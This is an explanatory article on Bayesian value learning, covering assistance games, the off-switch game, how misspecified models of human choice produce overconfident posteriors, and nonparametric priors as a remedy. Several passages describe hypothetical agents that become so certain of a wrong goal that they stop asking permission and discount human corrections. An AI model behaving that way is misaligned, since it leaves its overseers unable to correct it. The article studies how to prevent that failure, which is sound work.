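# Keeping an AI's uncertainty about human preferences from collapsing: nonparametric priors, Safe Bayes and richer model spaces

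## How an agent learns preferences by Bayesian updating, and why its uncertainty matters

In value learning, an AI system infers what people want from their choices, corrections or instructions, and acts on what it infers. The alternative is to write the goal down in advance, which designers often get wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up again. A system that learns its goal from people can start out ignorant and improve, but it can also become so sure of a wrong goal that nothing people later say or do makes much difference.

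### From choices to beliefs

Most of the theory is Bayesian. The agent starts with a set of candidate reward functions, each of which scores every outcome or action by how good it is for the person, and a prior, which assigns each candidate a starting probability. The approach goes back to Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 paper *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which addressed the problem of inferring the reward an expert is pursuing from the expert's behaviour. Earlier methods chose a single reward function, although many usually fit the behaviour equally well. Ramachandran and Amir instead derived a probability distribution over the whole set.

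Behaviour tells the agent nothing, though, until it has some assumption about how preferences turn into behaviour. This assumption is the human model. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, on which people tend to pick the better option and slip more often when the options are close in value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it for every kind of feedback a robot might receive. In its simplest form, the probability that a person with reward function r picks option c is

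P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ open to her. The number β, the inverse temperature, sets how reliable she is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she always takes the best option. There are other plausible models of a noisy chooser. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment (2024)* points to random-utility models, common in marketing research, in which a random disturbance shifts the value of each option and the person then picks the highest.

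Given a human model, Bayes' rule fixes how the agent should revise its beliefs after seeing a choice:

P(r | c) = P(c | r) · P(r) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The result is the posterior, and it serves as the prior for the next observation.

Suppose an agent buys ice cream for someone and considers two hypotheses, that she values vanilla at 1 and chocolate at 0, or the reverse. It starts at even odds and assumes β = 2, so that on either hypothesis she picks her favourite about 88% of the time. Each time she picks vanilla, the odds on the vanilla hypothesis rise by a factor of e², about 7.4. After five vanillas, the odds are roughly 22,000 to 1. If the agent had assumed β = 1, the same five choices would have brought the odds to only 148 to 1. Much of the agent's certainty therefore comes from its model of the human, which its designer chose before seeing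 any data.

The recipe covers more than purchases. Jeon and colleagues apply it to demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections and the off switch. In each case the designer has to specify which options the person was choosing among and what robot behaviour each option corresponds to. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it running. The robot should therefore infer that she prefers what it had done so far, followed by staying still, to the full course it was about to complete.

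The agent often cannot see which options the person had, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about them can damage the inference. Suppose the shop had no chocolate on any of those five days. Then the purchases carried no information about her taste and the odds should still be even, but the agent has put them at 22,000 to 1. Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that none of the agent's hypotheses matches the process that produced the data. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round (2026)* makes the more general point that how a robot's belief changes depends on the person's entire policy, including what she would have done in other circumstances, as well as on the one action the robot observed.

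The agent picks the action with the highest expected reward under its posterior. To calculate an action's expected reward, it scores the action under each candidate reward function, weights each score by that candidate's probability, and adds them up. Computing the full posterior often takes too much computation, so some systems keep only the reward function that fits best, which leaves them no uncertainty to consider when choosing actions.

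### A game in which only the person knows the goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this picture into a two-player game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but the reward depends on a parameter θ that only the human observes. If the human wants coffee in the morning, the robot's job is to help her get it, not to want coffee itself. The team proved that the two can play optimally while the robot tracks only the current state of the world and its posterior over θ.

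In their worked example, a person values paperclips at θ and staples at 1 − θ, with θ anywhere between 0 and 1. She makes two items by hand while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot assumes that she makes two staples if θ is below one third, two paperclips if it is above two thirds, and one of each in between. If the robot sees two staples, its posterior is uniform from 0 to one third, with a mean of one sixth. At that mean, 90 staples are worth 75 and the mixed batch is worth 50, so the robot makes staples.

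The example matters for any method that relies on a model of human behaviour, because it shows that sensible people can have a reason to depart from what the robot assumes about them. A person with θ = 0.49 gets slightly more from making two staples (1.02) than from making one of each (1). But two staples would mislead the robot into making 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, when the mixed batch is worth 50. She does better to give up 0.02 and make one of each, which leads the robot to make the mixed batch. In the optimal solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, but a robot that assumed she was only maximising her immediate reward would expect that only when θ is exactly one half. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tell designers to expect such departures.

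Researchers now usually call these assistance games. For years, the examples had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) moved to the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house. The assistant cannot see the plan, which is one of more than 10^400 possibilities. A simulated player working alone finished 70.8% of the house by placing or removing blocks 200 times. With the assistant, the pair finished 79.8% and the player took 158 such actions. In one episode, the assistant built the walls too tall, the player broke one block, and the assistant worked out the right height and broke the other extra blocks. The simulated tests used the same human model that the assistant had trained with, so they could not show whether that model was wrong. A study with real players is better evidence of this, and the assistant significantly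 reduced the number of actions they took too.

Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots to produce answers that people rate highly. They argue that the method does not encourage a model to stay uncertain about a user's goals, and that it discourages clarifying questions.

### The off-switch game

However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also showed that once a robot can learn nothing further, its best policy is to maximise reward for the mean of its posterior. A very uncertain robot then behaves the same as a certain one if their means agree, so uncertainty affects behaviour only while the robot can still learn more.

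In the simplest case, a robot makes one decision and has one chance to learn what a person wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the robot three options. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for her to let it proceed or switch it off. The robot does not know the action's value to her, but she does. If she is rational, she stops the action exactly when its value is negative.

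Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −50 otherwise. Acting at once yields 10p − 50(1 − p) on average. Asking yields 10p on average, because she blocks the action when it is bad and the robot gets 0. Asking therefore beats acting by 50(1 − p).

| Robot's probability p that the action is good | Act at once | Ask first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 0.5 |
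| 0.998 | 9.88 | 9.98 | 0.1 |
| 0.999 | 9.94 | 9.99 | 0.05 |

(Below p = 5/6 acting loses on average, so the robot's fallback is to switch itself off, and asking beats that by 10p.)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. When the robot's belief follows a bell curve, the gain grows with the width of the curve and falls to zero as the width does.

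The result depends on the link between her decision and the action's value. If a coin toss worked the switch, waiting would be worth some mixture of acting and switching off, and a mixture cannot beat the better of the two. Real people fall somewhere between the rational chooser and the coin. Let her answer wrongly one time in twenty, whatever the stakes. At p = 0.9 the robot still does much better to ask, by 8.3 to 4. Above about p = 0.99 it does better to act, even if asking costs nothing. For a bell-curve belief with mean μ and variance σ², the team wrote the gain as

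σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(correction),

where the slope is how steeply her chance of approving rises with the action's value, and a correction is her overruling the robot's best guess. A robot that is unsure, and faces a discerning person, asks. A robot with no doubt at all is willing to wait only for someone perfectly rational. Sometimes this is the right behaviour: their example is an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch.

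A designer also can't simply make the robot as unsure as possible. In their calculations, the robot produced the most value when its belief was exactly as wide as the correct posterior, and excess uncertainty reduced that value more as the number of possible actions grew. They concluded that an under-confident agent is ineffective, while one that is "overconfident in its utility evaluations will be difficult to correct".

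### When the reason to ask runs out

Questions also take up people's time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning (2026)*, which adapts assistance games to assistants built on language models, includes penalties for reading a question, writing an answer and receiving the wrong help. With a penalty of 0.1 per question, the robot in the example above stops asking once p passes 0.998. This is reasonable if the robot really is right that often, because asking permission before lifting every mug would make it much less useful.

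The p in this calculation is the robot's own estimate, which can be wrong. If the robot believes p = 0.999 but actions of this kind turn out well only nine times in ten, it calculates that acting without asking is better by 0.05. In fact, acting yields 4 on average, while asking would yield 8.9 after subtracting the penalty for the query. Once the robot is certain, it sees no reason to ask, whether or not the evidence justified its certainty.

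In an online forum discussion about how fragile the off-switch result is, one commenter made the same point with ice cream. If an AI is convinced that you love vanilla, the commenter wrote, begging it for chocolate will not change its mind, and it may decide that you have a bias against admitting to such plain tastes. In the agent's model of humans, a vanilla lover asks for chocolate by mistake about 12% of the time. When the agent at 22,000 to 1 hears a request for chocolate, it divides the odds by 7.4, which leaves them at about 3,000 to 1 for vanilla. After a single vanilla purchase, the same request would have returned it to even odds.

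A reply to that comment named three standard approaches to the problem: nonparametric models, Safe Bayes, and including many different models in the space of possibilities. Another participant thought it impossible to remove all error from models of humans, and so preferred systems that can tolerate a wrong model, perhaps by staying uncertain over several.

These proposals fall into two families. One enlarges the set of hypotheses. A nonparametric prior spreads probability over an infinite-dimensional set, such as all smooth reward functions, while a mixture spreads it over many separate models. An agent might also use richer accounts of how people choose, or add hypotheses when none fits. Even a small addition can matter a great deal. If the ice-cream agent had allowed a one in ten chance that the shop stocked no chocolate all week, five vanillas would have left it a little under 6 to 1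 in favour of vanilla, and one request for chocolate could have changed what the agent ordered. However, someone would have had to think of that possibility to include it.

The other family of methods changes the update. An agent can raise each likelihood to a power below 1, called the learning rate, so that each observation changes its beliefs less. With a power of one half, five vanilla choices bring the ice-cream agent's odds to 148 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1. Safe Bayes, developed by the statistician Peter Grünwald, chooses the power from the data. Other methods aim to keep beliefs broad however much data arrives. Slowing the update doesn't require anyone to guess what went wrong in the shop, but it discounts good evidence along with bad.

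## What an overconfident posterior is

A posterior is overconfident when it is narrower than the agent's accuracy justifies. If an agent is 99% sure of something, but beliefs it reaches in the same way are right only 80% of the time, it should have been 80% sure. An agent can follow Bayes' rule exactly and still be overconfident. The ice-cream agent did, and reached odds of 22,000 to 1 from five purchases in a shop that had no chocolate.

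### The least wrong hypothesis

In a value learner's model, either the candidate reward functions or the human model can be misspecified. The ice-cream agent had a sound list of rewards but was wrong about what the shop stocked. Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, but that more data generally cannot repair a misspecified model.

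Statisticians often measure how far a hypothesis is from the truth by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(g, f) = Σ g(x) · log[g(x) / f(x)],

where g(x) is the true probability of observation x, f(x) is its probability under the hypothesis, and the sum runs over everything the agent might observe. This is the average log-likelihood that the agent loses per observation by predicting with f when g is true. It is zero only if the two match. In a misspecified space, the hypothesis with the smallest divergence is the pseudo-true model.

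Bayesian updating tends towards that hypothesis because differences in fit add up. Each observation adds log[f₁(x) / f₂(x)] to the log odds of hypothesis 1 over hypothesis 2. Over many independent observations, the average addition approaches D₂ − D₁, so the log odds grow roughly as n(D₂ − D₁). With enough data, even a small gap leads to near-certainty. Only the gap matters, so a hypothesis that fits the data badly can still get nearly all the posterior probability if the alternatives fit worse.

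In the shop with no chocolate, the customer buys vanilla every time. Each purchase has probability 0.88 under the hypothesis that she prefers vanilla and 0.12 under the hypothesis that she prefers chocolate, which gives divergences of 0.13 and 2.13. The gap of 2 is why each purchase multiplied the agent's odds on vanilla by e². The pseudo-true model is that she prefers vanilla, even if she would have bought chocolate every day had it been available.

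Berk (1966) proved the first general theorem about this in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses, which later work describes as those closest to the truth in KL divergence. The set may contain more than one hypothesis, and the posterior need not converge within it. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior shrinks to a single point, again without assuming that the model is correct.

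### Wrong width and wrong centre

In *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) worked out the shape of the posterior as well as its location. In the simplest version of their result, the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, a finite list of continuous parameters describes the hypotheses, and the likelihood varies smoothly around a unique pseudo-true value θ*. The prior must have positive density around θ*, and there must be statistical tests that can distinguish θ* from values some distance away. Such tests exist whenever the parameter range is closed and bounded and the likelihood is suitably continuous.

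Under these conditions the posterior approaches a bell curve centred on the parameter value that best fits the data. For a single parameter its variance is 1/(nV), where V measures how sharply the KL divergence curves upwards around θ*. But the best-fitting value varies from one dataset to the next, with variance J/(nV²), where J is the variance of the slope of one observation's log-likelihood at θ*. If the model is right, J equals V and the two variances are equal. If it is wrong, they generally differ, and then an interval holding 95% of the posterior probability will contain θ* in more or fewer than 95% of datasets.

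Suppose an agent estimates how much someone likes a dish by averaging n of her ratings, and assumes the ratings scatter around her real opinion with a standard deviation of 1. Its 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96/√n. If the true scatter is 1.3, that interval contains her opinion 87% of the time, and if it's 3, less than half the time. Misspecification can also make an agent underconfident. If the true scatter is 0.5, the interval is wider than it needs to be. *The Well-Tempered Likelihood* (2026) includes a Gaussian example with a scatter of 1.3, in which the standard interval keeps shrinking as data accumulate while its coverage stays wrong.

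An agent can make the same kind of mistake by counting one decision as several. If the ice-cream customer bought all five vanillas at once for the freezer, the agent saw one choice, and its odds should be 7.4 to 1.

In these cases the posterior at least has the right centre, but a posterior can also concentrate around the wrong value. Suppose the diner adds a point to every rating out of politeness. The average then approaches her opinion plus one, and after 100 ratings the agent's interval extends only 0.2 either side of the average, so it will almost certainly miss her real opinion. The agent couldn't detect this from her ratings, because they look exactly like those of someone who likes the dish one point more. It has the right distribution for the ratings but misinterprets them. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026) describes a similar problem in economics,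 where a model can fit the data and still miss the quantity of interest, and calls it econometric rather than statistical misspecification.

They also asked when a Bayesian who accepts that the model may be wrong should still end up certain of the pseudo-true value. They studied a class of linear problems in which the researcher knows the distribution of the data exactly, so there is no sampling noise. Within the family of priors they considered, the researcher became certain only if the prior treated misspecification as negligible. A researcher with such a prior keeps believing that the error is as small as it can be, even after the data show that the model is badly wrong. Small changes to the prior left the researcher permanently uncertain. An agent that took errors in its model of humans seriously would therefore not usually become certain just from seeing a lot of behaviour.

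Coverage, or how often an interval contains the true value, still matters when the agent's model is wrong, because a person's liking for a dish is a fact about her whatever model the agent uses, and the agent will act on its estimate. *The Well-Tempered Likelihood* calls coverage "not particularly meaningful" under misspecification, which is a fair objection if the parameter only summarises data.

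A much larger space of hypotheses does not by itself avoid the problem. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed that the posterior still concentrates near the hypotheses closest to the truth among those the prior allows, provided the space is not too large and the prior puts enough probability near those hypotheses. When such conditions fail, the posterior may not concentrate there at all. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) demonstrated this failure in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, and Safe Bayes is meant to repair it.

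### Choosing between two wrong hypotheses

Sometimes no single hypothesis is closest to the truth. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied this case using a fair coin and two hypotheses about its bias. The same arithmetic applies to a person who picks vanilla exactly half the time and an agent that considers only two possibilities, that she picks it 40% or 60% of the time. Both hypotheses are equally wrong, each with a KL divergence of 0.020.

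If she picks vanilla x times in n choices, the likelihood is 0.4^x · 0.6^(n−x) on the first hypothesis and 0.6^x · 0.4^(n−x) on the second. Starting from even odds, the posterior odds of 40% against 60% are

(0.4^x · 0.6^(n−x)) / (0.6^x · 0.4^(n−x)) = (0.4/0.6)^(2x−n).

The exponent, 2x − n, is the number of vanillas minus the number of chocolates. Each vanilla cancels one chocolate, so 505 vanillas and 495 chocolates give the agent the same odds as ten vanillas in a row, 58 to 1 in favour of the 60% hypothesis.

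One might expect the choices to balance out over time, and as a proportion they do. The surplus of one flavour over the other still tends to grow, roughly as the square root of n. It is typically around 32 after 1,000 choices and around 1,000 after a million. But a surplus of 12 is enough to put the agent more than 99% behind one hypothesis, so moderate beliefs become rare. Yang and Zhu give the exact chances:

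| Choices observed | Chance that the posterior is between 0.01 and 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.272 |
| 10,000 | 0.0876 |
| 100,000 | 0.0277 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0088 |

In the limit, the agent is certain of 40% in half of all datasets and certain of 60% in the other half, although the data favour neither. It also doesn't stay certain of the same one. *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* (Autzen, 2017) connects this with Berk's theorem. When several hypotheses tie for closest, the posterior alternates between them.

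With 510 vanillas in 1,000 choices, the odds are about 3,300 to 1 for the 60% hypothesis, though a person who picks evenly will choose vanilla at least that often 27% of the time. The 60% hypothesis predicts about 600 vanillas, and 510 is nearly six standard deviations below that. The 40% hypothesis fits even worse, and the posterior reflects only how the two compare. The robot in the off-switch example, with a penalty of 0.1 per question, stopped asking at a probability of 0.998. Here a surplus of 16 in either direction takes the agent past that probability, and a surplus at least that large occurs in nearly two thirds of datasets of 1,000 choices.

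An exact tie is unusual, but a near-tie causes much the same trouble for a long time. If we replace the 40% hypothesis with 42%, which is slightly closer to the truth, each choice adds an average of 0.0074 to the log odds in its favour. The random variation from a single choice is about 0.36, almost fifty times as large. The advantage grows in proportion to n, while the noise grows only in proportion to the square root of n, so the better hypothesis wins eventually. After 1,000 choices it is ahead by 7.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 11.5, and in 14.8% of datasets that size the agent is more than 99% sure of the worse hypothesis. Yang and Zhu found that this happens in more than 1% of datasets for every n from 36 to 11,611, and few people will ever make that many ice-cream purchases for an agent to learn from.

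This happens only if the two hypotheses err in opposite directions. If the agent compares 40% with 42%, both are too low, so the posterior settles on 42% without such reversals.

Yang and Zhu studied why Bayesian methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees often report probabilities close to 100% for trees that contradict one another. In one simulation, they generated DNA sequences from a known tree, letting some sites evolve faster than others, and then analysed them with a model that assumed the same rate at every site. With sequences of 10,000 sites, the method gave a wrong tree more than 99% probability in 16.6% of datasets, even though the true tree was always among the candidates. Similarly, the agent can become confident in the wrong goal even when the right one is on its list, because another part of its model is wrong.

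Autzen argues that in a tie the agent's probabilities ought to approach one half each, or at least that strong confidence in either hypothesis ought to become rare. Yang and Zhu consider another view, that the agent applied Bayes' rule correctly and the user is at fault for leaving out the truth. The agent assumed that the rate was 40% or 60%, and its odds are correct on that assumption. Including the missing hypothesis does help. If the agent had given a one-in-a-million chance to a rate of 50%, then 510 vanillas in 1,000 would have put that hypothesis ahead by about 25 to 1. This is a good reason to add hypotheses, but if the designer still leaves some out, the agent won't warn of this by becoming less sure.

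How the agent frames the question matters too. Suppose it allows every rate from 0 to 100% and asks whether she prefers vanilla (a rate above half) or chocolate (a rate below half). If the true rate is exactly half, the agent's estimate of the rate settles on 50%, but its probability that she prefers vanilla never settles. Across large datasets, that probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it exceeds 0.9 one time in ten. The agent could stock a freezer well using the estimated rate, but it would be acting on noise if it relied on the conclusion that she prefers vanilla. Autzen proved that if the agent rules out a band of rates around half, it again becomes certain of one side or the other.

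### When to expect overconfidence

*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich et al., 2020) documented this problem in prominent applications of model comparison in macroeconomics and brain imaging. The posterior often concentrated on a single model when no model was clearly better by other measures of fit or forecasting, and a moderate change in the sample could move it to a different model. If similar samples make an agent nearly certain of different things, its certainty isn't justified in either case.

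To find out when this happens, they derived how much the log odds between two linear regression models vary across datasets from the same source. If the log odds vary a lot, the posterior will usually be close to 0 or 1, and chance in the sample largely determines which. In the ice-cream tie, the log odds after 1,000 choices have a standard deviation of 12.8, while 99% confidence requires log odds of only 4.6.

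Oelrich and colleagues concluded that overconfidence is likely when the models approximate the true process in very different ways, when they are very flexible and share little of that flexibility, and when they underestimate how variable the data are. A value learner can easily meet the last condition. If its designer sets β too high, it underestimates how often people make mistakes and infers too much from each choice. The condition about flexibility suggests that giving the agent several elaborate models of people may not solve the problem, since each may be wrong in its own way.

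### Certainty with and without warrant

We therefore have to judge an agent's confidence by how the agent reached it. Suppose half the customers in a town prefer vanilla and half prefer chocolate, and each buys her favourite 88% of the time when the shop has both. An agent with β = 2 sees one customer buy vanilla five times.

| State | What the shop had | What the agent assumed | Agent's probability that she prefers vanilla | How often that is true |
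|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted certainty | Both flavours | Both flavours | 99.995% | 99.995% |
| False certainty | Only vanilla | Both flavours | 99.995% | 50% |
| Undecided | Only vanilla | Only vanilla | 50% | 50% |

The agent cannot tell from its posterior whether its certainty is warranted, because the same five purchases produce the same posterior either way. A sixth vanilla would raise it equally in both cases. Comparing the purchases with the agent's predictions would not help yet either, because a customer who prefers vanilla and can choose freely buys five in a row 53% of the time. The comparison would help after fifty vanillas in a row, which such a customer would buy less than one time in 500, but by then the agent would have been acting on its mistake for weeks.

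The undecided agent has an accurate posterior, and no number of further purchases from that shop will narrow it. Both hypotheses predict vanilla every time, so each purchase leaves the odds unchanged. Yang and Zhu found the same for identical models, whose probabilities stay at one half however much data arrives. This is a failure of identifiability, and the agent needs a different kind of evidence, such as a purchase from a shop that sells chocolate. An agent that is unsure only because it has seen very little needs just a few more ordinary choices.

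If the customer names her favourite correctly 88% of the time, asking her raises the undecided agent's chance of ordering the right flavour from 50% to 88%. The falsely certain agent would gain just as much if it followed her answer, but it expects no benefit from asking.

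## Nonparametric priors: allowing almost any reward function

One way to avoid false certainty is to rule out very few reward functions at the start. Suppose an agent is learning how sweet a customer likes her ice cream, and its candidate rewards are all straight lines, so that more sugar is either always better or always worse. If she likes medium sweetness best, none of the lines is right, and with enough data the agent will become certain of a wrong one. With a nonparametric prior over all smooth curves, the agent could learn her preference.

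Two kinds of nonparametric prior appear in work on value learning. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and it suits an agent that doesn't know the shape of a person's reward function. A Dirichlet process is a probability distribution over probability distributions. It suits an agent that observes many people and doesn't know how many different reward functions they have between them.

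### Gaussian processes

With a Gaussian process prior, the agent's beliefs about the reward at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The designer supplies a mean, usually zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the rewards at x and x′. The squared-exponential kernel is a common choice:

k(x, x′) = v · exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²).

Here v is the prior variance, and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the reward can change. The rewards at two inputs have a correlation of 0.61 if the inputs are one length scale apart and 0.01 if they are three apart.

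Suppose the customer rates one ice cream, and her rating y equals her true reward plus Gaussian noise with variance s. For an ice cream whose sugar content differs by d, the agent's posterior has

mean = k(d) · y / (v + s) and variance = v − k(d)² / (v + s),

where k(d) is the kernel at distance d. The agent makes similar, confident predictions for similar ice creams, and its beliefs about very different ones stay close to the prior.

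### Schwartz's theorem

The case for nonparametric priors rests largely on a theorem that Lorraine Schwartz proved in 1965. Suppose the observations are independent draws from a distribution g. Schwartz's condition is that the prior Π gives positive probability to every KL neighbourhood of g:

Π(f : D(g, f) < ε) > 0 for every ε > 0.

If statistical tests can also reliably tell g apart from distributions outside some region around it, the posterior probability of that region approaches 1 as data accumulate. Joseph Doob's earlier theorem, from 1949, allows exceptions on any set of truths to which the prior gives probability zero. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) credits Schwartz's approach with removing these exceptions. They matter in practice. Doob's theorem guarantees nothing for the agent that considered only vanilla rates of 40% and 60%,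 because that agent gave probability zero to the true rate of 50%.

That agent fails Schwartz's condition too. Both its hypotheses have a KL divergence of 0.020 from the truth, and its prior gives no probability to anything closer. A uniform prior over all rates satisfies the condition. For instance, it gives a probability of 2% to rates between 49% and 51%, all of which have divergences below about 0.0002. After seeing vanilla chosen 510 times in 1,000, an agent with the uniform prior would be 95% sure that the rate is between 48% and 54%, whereas the agent with two hypotheses gave odds of 3,300 to 1 for a rate of 60%.

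A Gaussian process can do the same for functions. With a squared-exponential kernel, it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of every continuous function on a bounded range. Suppose the human model is correct, and a small change in someone's reward only slightly changes how she chooses. Then Schwartz's condition holds for any continuous reward function she might have, and an agent that sees enough choices across the full range of sweetness will learn the distribution of her choices. It won't become certain of something false merely because the designer failed to list the right reward function.

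But the theorem concerns the distribution of the observations, and the agent wants to know the reward behind them. *Bayesian Deep Generative Models for Multiplex Networks with Multiscale Overlapping Clusters* (2024) describes the same gap between learning a probability density and learning the parameters that produced it, in a model of networks. The agent with the polite diner, for example, had the right distribution for her ratings but was wrong about her opinion by one point. The theorem also does not establish how much data the agent will need.

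### Learning a reward from behaviour

A value learner usually sees actions, with no numerical ratings. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, combined a Gaussian process with a form of Boltzmann rationality that applies to whole paths. Their method looks for the reward values and kernel settings that maximise

log P(demonstrations | reward) + log P(reward values, kernel settings).

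The first term measures how well the reward explains the demonstrations, and the second favours simple functions. The kernel has a separate weight for each input, so the method can also learn which inputs matter.

Levine and colleagues tested their Gaussian process method on a simulated 32 × 32 grid scattered with coloured objects. The true reward was positive near objects of two particular colours, negative near the first colour alone and zero elsewhere. No linear function of the distances to the objects can represent that reward. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the method performed as well as if it had known the true reward, and linear methods did worse. In a driving simulator, people demonstrated driving as fast as possible except near police vehicles, and the Gaussian process again recovered the rule more accurately than linear methods. Levine and colleagues chose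 tasks that were hard for linear methods, and they expected a linear method to do about as well if the designer already knew the right features.

However, their agent did not keep its uncertainty. To make the calculation manageable, they estimated the reward at a limited set of points and, given those values, set the variance everywhere else to zero. They suggested that a later system could use the variance to avoid situations where the reward was uncertain, or to request demonstrations there.

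Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, used the variance to choose questions. Their robot shows a person two trajectories, A and B, and asks which she prefers. Their human model is the probit model, which gives

P(she picks A) = Φ((R(A) − R(B)) / (√2 · σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and σ sets how noisy her answers are. Only differences in reward affect her answers, so they fix the reward of one reference point at zero. The robot looks for a pair where it can't predict her answer but thinks that she will find the choice easy.

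In their user study, ten people taught a robot to play a kind of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person privately gave the targets scores from 2 to 9. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, and did not know where the targets were. It learned three reward models, each from 15 comparisons:

| Reward model | Questions | Correct predictions of new answers | Rating of the final shot (1 to 9) |
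|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Chosen by the robot | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear | Chosen by the robot | 62% | 3.4 |

A linear reward is always highest at an extreme of speed or angle, so the linear model could not produce a shot at a target in the middle. The prediction scores are based on only five test questions per person, but the ratings of the final shot differ a lot.

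Later work has extended this approach. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, proved that for common kernels the number of comparisons an agent needs grows at the same rate as the number of numerical scores it would need. This is encouraging because people find comparing two options easier than scoring them. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, designed a method for personalising assistive devices such as exoskeletons, and tested it on simulated users whose rewards depended on eight outcomes. A linear model's error in predicting preferences never fell below 10%. The Gaussian process's error did, after 413 well-chosen comparisons or 958 random ones. At two minutes per comparison, 413 would take a person almost 14 hours, although about 50 were enough when the test left out pairs that the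 user valued almost equally. The method also worked for simulated users whose rewards came from other families of functions, and its error after 1,000 comparisons was between 6.4% and 7.7% for every family. Park and Collins have not yet tried it on real people.

A nonparametric prior can help an agent stay correctable only if the calculation preserves the uncertainty. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 100 small grid worlds. The paper's method puts a joint Gaussian distribution on the long-run values of the available actions, which becomes a Gaussian process when the set of situations is continuous, and derives the rewards from those values. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward 90.1% of the time, compared with 52.1% for an earlier method that kept only a single estimate of the action values. When the methods could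 choose which demonstrations to request, the earlier, overconfident method stopped improving after ten requests. The simulated experts followed the Boltzmann model that both methods assume, so the results are evidence that the new calculation preserves uncertainty, but they don't show whether that uncertainty would be right for real people.

Systems built on language models are further from the nonparametric ideal. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), the standard reward models used to train them predict a single number and don't account for the uncertainty that comes from limited data. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) adds uncertainty with little compute by calculating it for only the network's last layer, which has about 512 parameters. This captures uncertainty about how much weight to give each of the network's features, but not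 about whether they are the right features.

### Confidence far from the data

A Gaussian process's uncertainty about unfamiliar options depends heavily on its length scale. Suppose the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.1, and the customer has given one ice cream a rating of 2, where 0 is average. The agent must predict how much she would like one with three more spoonfuls of sugar.

| Length scale (spoonfuls) | Predicted reward | Remaining variance | 95% range |
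|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.00 | −1.9 to 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.67 | −0.5 to 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.74 | 0.17 | 0.9 to 2.5 |

The same rating leaves one agent with no idea whether she will like the sweeter ice cream and another almost certain that she will. They differ only in how quickly the designer assumed that tastes change with sweetness. All three priors satisfy Schwartz's condition, so the agents would eventually agree if she rated ice creams at every level of sweetness. Until then, an agent's confidence about the levels she hasn't tried comes from the length scale.

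The agent also won't necessarily become less confident when its predictions are wrong, because the formula for the variance contains the distance to the observation but not the rating. Suppose the agent with a length scale of 10 serves the sweeter ice cream and the customer rates it −2, more than seven standard deviations below what the agent predicted. Its variance for an ice cream halfway between the two still falls to 0.05, as it would have if she had given another 2.

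This happens because the length scale and the noise are fixed. If the agent learns them too, as it learns the kernel settings in Levine and colleagues' method, a surprising rating can lead it to conclude that tastes change faster than it thought, or that her ratings are noisier. Either conclusion increases the variance. When people give comparisons instead of ratings, the variance does depend on their answers, but in the approximation Bıyık and colleagues use, no set of answers can make the agent less sure about a reward than it was at the start.

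### Dirichlet processes and several reward functions

If the agent pools data from many people and fits a single reward function, it may learn an average that suits none of them. A Dirichlet process lets the agent infer from the data how many types of people there are, so the designer doesn't have to fix the number in advance.

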